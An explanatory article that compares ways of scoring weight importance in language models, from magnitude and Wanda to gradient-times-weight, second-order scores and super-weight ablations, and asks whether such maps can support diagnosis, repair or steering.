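# Parameter Importance Maps in Language Models: What They Offer for Debugging and Control

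## What is a parameter importance map, and what would make it useful?

A parameter importance map scores each weight in a neural network, or each group of weights, by how much the network's output depends on it. Engineers use these scores to shrink large language models by deleting the weights that have little effect, or to decide which weights to store at high precision. Some researchers also hope to use the map to find out why a model misbehaves and then change what it does. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) presents its scoring method as "a unified approach for analyzing, debugging, and controlling LLMs". Whether the scores can support these uses depends on what they measure, and explaining that requires some background on what the weights are and where they are in the network.

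### Weights, activations and neurons

A weight, or parameter, is a number that a model learns in training. A language model has millions to trillions of weights, arranged in matrices, and after training they stay the same whatever the user types. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The loss for a single prediction is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.01$.

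An activation is a number that the model computes while turning a particular input into a prediction. The same weights produce different activations for different inputs. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only a single run, while overwriting a weight changes the model slightly for every user and every prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the start of a *residual stream*, a running sum. Every layer reads from the stream by a matrix multiplication and adds its own result to it. The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

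Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head draws on; the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and how it writes that into the stream. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to put knowledge of a model's internals to practical use, it computes

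$$h = \sigma(x W_{up})\, W_{down}$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the stream, $W_{up}$ (the up projection) turns it into a longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $W_{down}$ (the down projection) brings the result back to the width of the stream. Many recent models add a third, gating matrix.

A neuron is one position in that longer list. Zhang and colleagues define it as a pair of weight vectors, one leading into the position and one leading out. The neuron's activation is the number at that position for a given input. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, each neuron has 8,192 weights. A feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a single layer of this width would have about 134 million feed-forward weights. "Neuron" is also used more loosely. In one of the methods that *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining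 Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines, a neuron is any single row or column of a weight matrix, including attention matrices.

Experimenters change weights in a few standard ways. Ablation removes a set of weights $S$, usually by setting them to zero, and measures what happens to some quantity $F$, such as the loss:

$$\Delta_F(S) = F(\theta \text{ with } S \text{ set to zero}) - F(\theta)$$

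where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the model. Pruning zeroes weights permanently. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and moves each weight in small steps against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. An engineer can also fine-tune only a selected subset and freeze the rest. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes every original weight: it leaves a matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ gets added to it. For a square matrix of width 4,096, with 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers.

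### A map depends on three choices

A model has a different importance map for each choice of unit $u$ to score, quantity $F$ for which the unit might matter, and set of inputs $D$ on which to measure it. Each score therefore has the form $s(u; F, D)$, and a claim that some weight "is important" is incomplete unless it specifies $F$ and $D$.

The unit can be anything from a single weight to a whole layer. Li and colleagues compared four published methods for locating the weights behind a model's safe behaviour and found four units in use: single weights, rows and columns, runs of consecutive layers, and the weights inside LoRA matrices. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, call the choice of unit the basis and run the same attribution method over several bases. They also score the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight.

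A map that scores smaller units is not automatically more useful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the individual weights, so a score for a single weight depends partly on the coordinates in which training happened to leave the model. But larger units such as neurons, attention heads and layers "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations", as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

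The quantity used to measure importance can be broad or narrow. The broad option is the loss on ordinary text, which ranks weights by how much they contribute to everything the model does. The narrow option is a measure of one behaviour, such as the probability of a correct answer to a certain kind of sum. A narrow map almost always needs a contrast, because weights that process English are involved in answering any sum and will also score high. Li and colleagues score the weights on a dataset for the behaviour and on a utility dataset of ordinary requests, then remove the second set of top-scoring weights from the first.

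A weight's importance depends on the input because a model doesn't use all of its weights on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The current activation vector may have no component in the directions a weight matrix reads from, so their product is zero. Or a neuron may be inactive, so its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero. The same weight can therefore have an importance score of zero on arithmetic prompts and a high score on French ones.

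### Diagnosis, repair and steering

Take an ordinary failure. Greg is walking with his three younger siblings, finds \$20 and splits it equally; how much does each get? There are four people, so the answer is \$5. A model that divides by three has left Greg out. (Datta and colleagues saw this very mistake in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after they had set some 8,000 of its weights to zero. A developer normally meets such a mistake in an intact model, with no idea where it comes from.)

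Diagnosing the failure means explaining why the model gets this question wrong but gets a similar one, "four siblings split \$20", right. Suppose a map highlights some weights, and the developer concludes that they handle counting the finder among the sharers. If this hypothesis is right, the model should also fail on the question about Maria and her two friends, and intervening on those weights should change how many people it counts but not how it divides. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. Intervening on the parts that an explanation names should produce the changes it predicts and leave unrelated behaviour as it was.

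To repair the error, the developer has to change the weights so that the model answers \$5 here and also answers correctly when the story has other names and sums. The change must not break cases the model already gets right. For example, if Greg splits the money *among* his three siblings and keeps none, the divisor is three, and a fix that always adds one person would produce a wrong answer. The developer doesn't need to know what caused the error. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sharing problems might fix it without revealing the cause.

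Steering means turning a tendency up or down, even when nothing is broken. A tutoring company might want the model to list who is sharing before it divides, while another customer wants only the number. This calls for a graded control, where scaling certain weights up a little makes the model spell out a little more and scaling them down makes it terser, while its answers stay correct at every setting.

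Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish localising, which they liken to diagnosis, from steering, their word for any intervention. It makes sense to treat repair separately from both because a repair is judged on particular cases, including those that worked before the repair.

None of the three follows from finding a set of weights without which the model breaks, though that is the most striking result a map can deliver. In Llama 3.2 3B, Datta and colleagues masked about 1,500 weights, half a millionth of the model, and scores on most of their tests fell to near zero. The tests covered programming, school mathematics and commonsense reasoning. Weights whose removal ruins Greg's problem, its twin and a Python exercise alike cannot explain why an intact model gets only Greg's problem wrong. The damage also doesn't indicate how to change those weights to fix anything, since zero was a bad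 value for them but there may be no better value than the present one. Steering requires graded control, and a collapse when the weights are removed doesn't show that they determine what the intact model says. Orgad and colleagues read broad effects of this kind as a sign that the component plays a "generalized, entangled role".

The siblings example doesn't show that the masked weights count people, even though masking them made the model leave Greg out. Masking an equally large set of weights, chosen by the absolute value of the same score, made the model repeat "Greg" endlessly. Leaving out a sibling looks like one of many ways in which a damaged model can fail.

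### What a handle has to pass

A useful result would be a *handle*, meaning a set of weights whose adjustment changes a target behaviour predictably and with small side effects. Li et al. and Orgad et al. have each proposed criteria that a claim to have found one should meet. The two lists overlap a good deal, and together with the use of random controls they reduce to four tests.

Removing any set of weights has some effect, so removing the selected set $S$ has to have a larger effect than removing random weights. The relevant figure is $\Delta_F(S)$ minus the average $\Delta_F(R)$ over random sets $R$ of the same size. The random sets should match $S$ in more than size. Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues selected lie in the last layers, so a fair random set would come from those same layers and the same kinds of matrix, and preferably contain weights of similar magnitude. They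 instead compared their selection with equally large sets picked by gradient or by weight value, which did far less damage. This is decent evidence that their score finds something those two methods miss. The comparison is a weaker control for a claim about one behaviour, because any disturbance in the right layers might have the same effect.

Arora and colleagues show how a chance score can be mistaken for a result. On a common benchmark, methods rank a model's components, and the score is the area under a curve that shows how much of the behaviour survives as more components are kept. A random ranking still scores about 0.25. The curve has to reach 1 once every component is included, and if it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the last half of the range, the area under it is one quarter.

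Side effects have to be small, and researchers have to test for them broadly. Li and colleagues call the first requirement locality, meaning that constraining the weights for one behaviour should leave the model's other abilities unaffected. Work on *activation steering*, which alters activations during a run and leaves the weights alone, shows how much the breadth of testing matters. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and more. Some recent methods had beaten prompting on an earlier benchmark that checked for side effects only on fluency and relevance to the instruction. On the wider set of measures, none of them had a stronger effect than the better of two prompting baselines without also doing more harm on average. That average weights all the side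 effects equally, which is debatable.

The result also has to hold for other wordings, other topics and, ideally, other models. Maps face a further version of this test, which Li and colleagues call convergent identifiability. If a region of weights really belongs to a behaviour, two different datasets that exemplify the behaviour should pick out the same region. Measuring only the target behaviour can miss a failure to generalise. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones on the smaller model, most methods kept their intended effect, but the answers drifted further from the question for 11 of the 13 methods listed, including LoRA and prompting.

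The comparison that interpretability researchers have most often skipped is with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues complain of "grading on a curve", where new methods compete only with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and found that prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations, were not competitive. The ranking isn't settled, because *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. However, it tunes the steering strength separately for each direction, which isn't possible with a prompt.

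Changing weights also has a downside. In English, on the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues found that LoRA raised the expression of a target concept by 1.08 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for a good prompt. But LoRA lowered relevance to the user's instruction by 0.30 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

These experiments mostly concern activations, so they don't rank importance maps, but they do set a high bar for a method that requires access to the weights and a lot of computation. Orgad and colleagues, who are optimistic about surgical fixes to models, describe them as "not yet fully practical". The bar is lower for diagnosis, because a prompt can correct an error without explaining it. Telling the model to count everyone present may well get it to give Greg his \$5, but the developer still won't know why the model forgot him.

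## How are importance scores computed, and what does each measure?

The most direct way to score weights is to ablate them one at a time and measure the change in the loss. Le Cun, Denker and Solla called this change a weight's *saliency* in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same measure to models with very few nonzero weights.

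Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the effect takes far too long in an ordinary language model. A network with $m$ weights requires $m+1$ passes over the data, one for each deletion and one for the intact network (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr 2018, *SNIP*). With 3 billion weights and one second per pass, this would take about 95 years. Researchers therefore use scores that need less computation, most of which estimate the result of a deletion without carrying it out. These scores leave out different things, as a very small model can show.

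### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, $a = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, and computes

$$y = 0.1\,a + 4\,b$$

Its inputs are 0.1 and 4, its output is 2.5, and the target is 2. The loss is half the squared error, so $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)^2 = 0.125$.

Setting $b$ to zero gives an output of 0.5 and raises the loss by 1.0, to 1.125. Setting $a$ to zero gives an output of exactly 2 and lowers the loss by 0.125, to zero. On this input, the model depends heavily on $b$ and would do slightly better without $a$.

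### Magnitude, activations and relevance

A weight's magnitude, $|w|$, is the score that takes the least compute, since it requires no data and no run of the model. It rates $a$ as ten times as important as $b$. But $b$ is actually more important, because it multiplies a large input while $a$ multiplies a tiny one.

Wanda, a pruning method for language models, corrects for this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply each weight's magnitude by the size of the input it receives:

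$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over the tokens in a sample of text. The scores in the example are 0.5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Correcting for input size matters in large language models because a few positions in their activation vectors hold values about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% when they chose the weights by Wanda score and to 46.9% when they chose them by magnitude. Computing the Wanda scores took a single forward pass over 128 stretches of text.

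Wanda measures how much a weight contributes to the output of its own matrix. The score doesn't take into account what later layers do with that output, or the target of 2. Sun and colleagues also compare scores only among weights that feed the same output, which form one row of the matrix, and remove the same share from each row. They found that this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. So Wanda was built to rank weights within a row, and the pruning results are not evidence for using it to list the highest-scoring weights in a whole model.

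Layer-wise relevance propagation does take later layers into account. It starts with a relevance value at the model's output and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use it to score weights, at the cost of one forward and one backward pass. For a linear layer the rule is

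$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the input times the weight and $z_j$ is the sum of these products. If the relevance at the output is 2.5, then $a$ receives 0.5 and $b$ receives 2.0. These shares explain where the 2.5 came from. They would be the same if the target were 200.

### Gradients, and weights times gradients

A gradient depends on the target. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $g = \partial L / \partial w$ for every weight. In the example, the error is 0.5 and each weight's gradient is the error times that weight's input, so $g_a = 0.05$ and $g_b = 2$.

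Ranking weights by $|g|$ shows which would change the loss fastest if all of them moved by the same tiny amount, which is useful to know before a training step. It is an odd measure of importance, though, because adding 0.001 hardly alters a weight of 5 but doubles a weight of 0.001. The ranking also depends on the inputs' units. If someone recorded the second input as 40 instead of 4, $b$ would have to be ten times smaller, at 0.05, to give the same output, and the gradient for $b$ would be ten times larger.

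Multiplying the two removes this problem, since $w \cdot g$ comes to 1.0 for $b$ in either unit. Lee and colleagues reach the product by imagining a switch $c$ in front of each weight, so that the network uses $c \cdot w$. At $c = 1$ the weight is present and at $c = 0$ it is gone. The derivative of the loss with respect to $c$, taken at $c = 1$, is $w \cdot g$. Their score is its absolute value divided by the total over all weights:

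$$s_j = \frac{|w_j g_j|}{\sum_k |w_k g_k|}$$

This score was designed for pruning a network before training, when its weights are still at their random starting values. A connection with a high score strongly affects the loss in either direction, and is kept so that training can use it. It is a separate question whether the score also identifies what a trained model relies on.

Datta and colleagues apply the product to trained language models and keep its sign. Their Weight-Adjusted Gradient is

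$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\,w_i\, g_i$$

which gives $-0.25$ for $a$ and $-1.0$ for $b$. They concede that the product is old in pruning research, where it appears in first-order estimates of what deleting a weight does. Their claim to novelty is that earlier work treated it as a means to pruning and didn't study it in its own right. For a given loss and the same data, ranking by $|\mathrm{WAG}|$ produces the same order as SNIP, since dividing every score by one total leaves the order alone.

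What they add is a set of three theorems about the meaning of the product. For the simplest, let $u = \log |w|$. Then $w = \pm e^{u}$, so $\partial w / \partial u = w$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \cdot \frac{\partial w}{\partial u} = g\,w = -\mathrm{WAG}$$

Adding 0.01 to $u$ makes the weight about 1% larger, whatever its size. WAG is therefore the slope of the loss with respect to *relative* changes, where the plain gradient is its slope with respect to absolute ones. (A weight of exactly zero has no logarithm. Its WAG is zero however large its gradient, because no percentage change can move it.)

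Their next theorem turns this into a prediction. If every weight $w_i$ becomes $w_i(1 + \epsilon_i)$, for small $\epsilon_i$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_i \epsilon_i\, \mathrm{WAG}_i$$

Cutting $b$ by 1% means $\epsilon = -0.01$, so the loss should fall by 0.01. It actually falls by 0.0098.

The last theorem gives the largest first-order rise in the loss that relative weight changes of overall size $r$ can cause, where $\sqrt{\sum \epsilon_i^2} = r$. This rise is $r$ times the length of the WAG vector, and it occurs when each weight's relative change is proportional to minus its WAG. Datta and colleagues conclude that a trained model keeps the scales of its weights in a coordinated balance, which is most fragile at the weights with large $|\mathrm{WAG}|$. The theorem is correct, but it would hold just as well for an untrained network, because the gradient of any smooth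 function gives the direction of steepest increase in whatever coordinates one has chosen. The balance of scales is an interpretation consistent with the theorem but not established by it.

### Removing a weight is a 100% change

Deleting $b$ means $\epsilon = -1$. Put into the formula above, this predicts that the loss will fall by 1.0. It rises by 1.0.

The prediction fails because the slope of the loss changes along the way. If $t$ is the fraction by which someone cuts $b$, the exact change in the loss is

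$$\Delta L(t) = -t + 2t^2$$

For small $t$ the first term dominates, and shrinking $b$ reduces the loss because the output is too high. At $t = 0.25$ the output is exactly 2 and the loss is zero. Shrinking $b$ further makes the output too low. The loss returns to its starting value at $t = 0.5$, and by $t = 1$ it has risen by as much as the slope predicted it would fall. The gradient correctly indicates that $b$ is a little too large, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing $b$ entirely.

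Deleting a weight means setting $\epsilon = -1$, which turns the formula into $\Delta L \approx \mathrm{WAG}_i$. To first order, a positive score therefore predicts that deleting the weight will increase the loss, and a negative score predicts that deleting it will reduce the loss. Datta and colleagues found that task accuracy collapsed whether they masked the weights with the highest scores or those with the lowest. They didn't measure the loss itself, but the result is hard to reconcile with the first-order prediction unless the omitted terms dominate. They offer the worst-case theorem as an explanation, but it doesn't cover these experiments. The theorem applies to small changes, and masking 1,500 weights is a relative change of size $\sqrt{1500} \approx 39$. Also, for weights with negative scores, the worst direction is to increase their magnitude, and masking reduces it to zero.

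The accuracy of the first-order estimate in practice depends on what one removes. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used it to choose which parts of image networks to prune, and dropped the remaining terms largely because they required a lot of computation. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found "significant agreement" between first-order scores and the true effect of removal, also in image networks. However, *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier findings that the estimate can be inaccurate in deeper layers, where removing units with small scores can still raise the loss noticeably.

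*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence for first-order estimates in a language model, though for activations rather than weights. It scaled down the residual stream for one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct while the model worked through eight school mathematics problems. Among the positions with the largest effects, the median drop in the answer's log-probability was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. A median can hide large errors at individual positions, and a single weight acts on every token at once, so the result may not carry over to weights.

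Many researchers use the estimate to choose which components to test exactly. *Weight Patching* (2026) tests attention heads and neurons by moving weights between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Testing every component exactly would take too much compute, so it screens the whole model with a first-order score, but treats the exact interventions as more direct evidence. The score multiplies the gradient by the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, $g \cdot (w_{\text{tuned}} - w_{\text{base}})$. WAG is the case where the new value is zero. A weight can be important by one score and unimportant by the other, since its distance to zero and its distance to another trained value are largely unrelated.

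### Adding the curvature

The missing term in the example is the curvature, or second derivative, $h = \partial^2 L / \partial w^2$. A Taylor expansion for deleting one weight gives

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w g + \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$$

For $b$, the curvature is the square of its input, 16, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 16 \cdot 0.25 = 2.0$. Adding it to the first-order $-1.0$ gives $+1.0$, the true result. The match is exact because this loss is quadratic. A language model's loss also has higher-order terms, which this estimate leaves out.

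Le Cun and colleagues used only the second part, $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$. They assumed that training has converged, so the gradients are zero, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate effects. Computing all the $h$ values took about as much computation as computing the gradients. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters. After that the two diverged, partly because the interactions between weights were no longer negligible.

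Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, brought the interactions back in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights. Their score for weight $q$ is

$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

This score is the rise in the loss after deleting the weight and readjusting all the others to compensate as well as possible. In the two-weight model, someone who deletes $b$ can raise $a$ to 25 and get the old output back, so $b$ scores practically zero, as does $a$. With a variety of inputs, such a perfect substitution would no longer work, but the score would still measure how replaceable a weight is, not how much the model currently uses it.

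The choice of importance score affects which weights get deleted. Hassibi and Stork trained a network of nine weights on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice left a network that could still solve the task, and retraining didn't fix the other two. In every problem they examined, the Hessian's terms for interactions between weights were about as large as its terms for the curvature along individual weights. They also observe that pruning by magnitude amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions and that no weights interact.

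The full Hessian of a model with 3 billion weights has about $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes it. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, works on one matrix at a time and minimizes only the change in that matrix's output. The Hessian for this narrower goal depends only on the matrix's inputs. Sun and colleagues show that if one also ignores interactions between weights, the SparseGPT score reduces to the square of the Wanda score. The toy example fits this result, since half the squared Wanda scores are 0.125 and 2.0, the same as the Optimal Brain Damage scores. They match because the toy model is a single matrix and the loss is measured directly at its output.

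| Score | Formula | Cost | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w \rvert$ | none | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wanda | $\lvert w \rvert \cdot \lVert x \rVert_2$ | one forward pass | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient | $\lvert g \rvert$ | one forward and one backward pass | 0.05 | 2 |
| SNIP, before normalising | $\lvert w g \rvert$ | same as gradient | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| WAG | $-wg$ | same as gradient | −0.25 | −1.0 |
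| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | similar to gradient | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w^2 / 2[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ | grows with the square of the number of weights | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| First plus second order | $-wg + \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | gradient and curvature | −0.125 | +1.0 |
| Direct ablation | $L(w{=}0) - L$ | one forward pass per weight | −0.125 | +1.0 |

At a minimum of the loss, Optimal Brain Damage cannot give a negative score, so here it misses that the model is better off without $a$. This happens because it assumes that gradients are zero, which is often false. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) rarely observed zero gradients in trained image networks, and found that restoring the first-order term improved pruning significantly. In language models, rounding the weights to save memory causes the problem. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) found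 that deviations from the original weights build up from one column to the next until the first-order term is far from negligible. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) measured the step that the remaining gradient prescribes after a second-order method has repaired a rounded model. The step was larger than the repair in every layer, and more than ten times larger in most. Both language-model papers studied compressed models, so the assumption may still be tolerable for an uncompressed model on text like its training data.

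Even direct ablation misses interactions between weights when it deletes them one at a time. Deleting both weights gives an output of 0 and raises the loss by 1.875, while the separate effects, $-0.125$ and $+1.0$, add up to only 0.875. The remaining 1.0 is the interaction between $a$ and $b$. Because of it, deleting $a$ after $b$ raises the loss by 0.875 instead of lowering it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a component by how much the effect of deleting it grows once a primary set of components has been deleted. A dormant backup scores high on this measure and low on ordinary ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) adds that later layers can change their behaviour to partly make up for a deleted attention layer. The ablation score then includes this compensation, so it can be far too low as a measure of what the deleted layer was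 doing.

### What averaging does to a map

All of these numbers describe one input. A map requires many, and the order of operations then matters a great deal.

A second example for the two-weight model has the same inputs but a target of 3, much as the same words in a text can have different continuations. The output of 2.5 is now too low, so the gradient for $b$ is $-2$ and WAG is $+1.0$, compared with $-1.0$ on the first example. Over both examples, the signed average is zero and the average of the absolute values is 1.0. Deleting $b$ raises the average loss by 2.0, so a map built from signed averages would give a score of zero to the weight the model relies on most.

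Methods differ in whether they take the absolute value before or after summing or averaging. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) averages the product over the data and then takes the absolute value. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) multiplies a weight's magnitude by the sum of its absolute gradients over the steps of a fine-tuning run, so gradients with opposite signs at different steps cannot cancel. Taking the absolute value for every example would be more thorough but takes more computation, because an ordinary backward pass over a batch returns only the summed gradient.

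On text like the training data, the gradients from different examples should cancel, because training stops roughly where they balance. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the usual defence of first-order scores, that the gradient's average tends to zero but its variance doesn't, and the variance still carries information about the weight. The two-example model is at such a balance, and Optimal Brain Damage gives the exact average effect of deleting each weight, 0.125 for $a$ and 2.0 for $b$. Half the average of $(wg)^2$, which uses a common estimate of curvature from gradients, gives 0.031 and 0.5. Both values are too small by a factor of four, so their ratio is still correct.

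Gradient scores also have a less obvious bias, which comes from the loss. For the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient at that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$. All else being equal, a token predicted with 50% probability counts fifty times as much in a gradient map as one predicted with 99%. A gradient map of ordinary text therefore mostly reflects the tokens the model is unsure about. The weights behind its most reliable answers can score close to zero, even though deleting them would ruin those answers. Direct ablation and Wanda don't have this bias.

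All of these scores except magnitude also depend on which examples are averaged. Hatefi and colleagues, for example, average relevance over a set of reference samples, and they get different maps from general text than from examples of one task.

Averaging over the weights in a layer also loses information. Datta and colleagues found that average WAG is close to zero in every layer of the three models they examined, because positive and negative scores cancel out. The average of $|\mathrm{WAG}|$ is highest in the early to middle layers, but the individual weights with the most extreme scores are mostly in the last layer.

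These results are compatible. In Gemma3-12B, the last layer held at most 6,665 of the selected weights, out of 224 million. Even if each of them scored a thousand times the layer's typical value, they would raise its average by only about 3%. The average mostly reflects the layer's ordinary weights, not the few that rank at the top. A developer looking for the most important layer would therefore get the early-to-middle layers from average scores and the last layer from the top-ranked weights, even with the same model, data and formula.

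## What does it show when removing a few weights breaks the model?

One way to check a ranking of weights is to delete the top ones. In several language models, deleting a single well-chosen weight out of billions turns the output into gibberish. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named such a weight a *super weight*. Its main example is in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta.

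They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. Zeroing the super weight raised Llama-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut its mean accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they instead kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

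### How one weight affects every prediction

Llama's feed-forward parts multiply the output of the up projection by the output of a gating matrix before the down projection. In the third layer of Llama-7B, the result contains one unusually large number, at position 7,003. Each output of the down projection is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, and the super weight is the weight on position 7,003 in the sum for coordinate 3,968 of the residual stream. Because both the weight and the incoming number are large, their product dominates the sum and gives coordinate 3,968 an enormous value, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation and others call a massive activation.

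The value persists because the residual stream is a running sum. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces such values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the stream for a few tokens. The middle blocks' contributions to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so they barely change the total. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

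In between, the spike changes what the later layers receive, because each block first rescales its input vector to a fixed length. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the others around 1. Rescaling it to length 64 reduces the spike to 63.9 and the others to about 0.06, whereas without the spike the others would have stayed near 1. The later layers therefore get almost the same vector for this token whatever the text is about. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these near-constant vectors "implicit parameters". Many attention heads direct much of their attention to such tokens, which biases the heads towards short-range connections in the text.

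Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the super activation by 75%. The model then gave more probability to very common tokens, with about twice as much to "the", five times as much to the full stop and ten times as much to the comma. The intact model continued "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", which it gave a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top guess was "the", at 9.0%.

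Losing the super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the super activation by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity stayed above 700. The 42% may be too high, because they report identical scores for the repaired and intact models, to two decimals, on two of the seven tests (HellaSwag and Winogrande), which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. The rest of the damage presumably comes from losing the weight's effect on other tokens, since the weight contributes to the same coordinate for every token.

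To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt and look for a layer where the down projection has a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. They then delete that weight and repeat until the large spikes have mostly gone. They found between one and six super weights per model this way, without using gradients. Their list for OLMo-7B, a 32-layer open model, includes one in layer 24, although they say that super weights always lie in an early layer.

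### The same weights on a thousand passages

A single prompt can't show whether the spikes depend on the input. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tested OLMo-1B, a smaller counterpart of OLMo-7B, on 1,000 random passages of Wikipedia text. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of them, and only 58 positions ever did. So the spikes are a stable property of the model, at least on encyclopaedia articles.

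This doesn't mean all nine weights are critical. They are spread over layers 1 to 12, whereas Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. Subramanian and colleagues deleted those two. They also deleted the known super weights in four more models. In five others, they deleted the two largest down-projection weights instead. ARC-Easy consists of four-choice school science questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

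| Model | Chosen by | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | spikes | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | spikes | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | spikes | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | spikes | 1 | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | spikes | 3 | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | magnitude | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
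| Llama-3.2-3B | magnitude | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | magnitude | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
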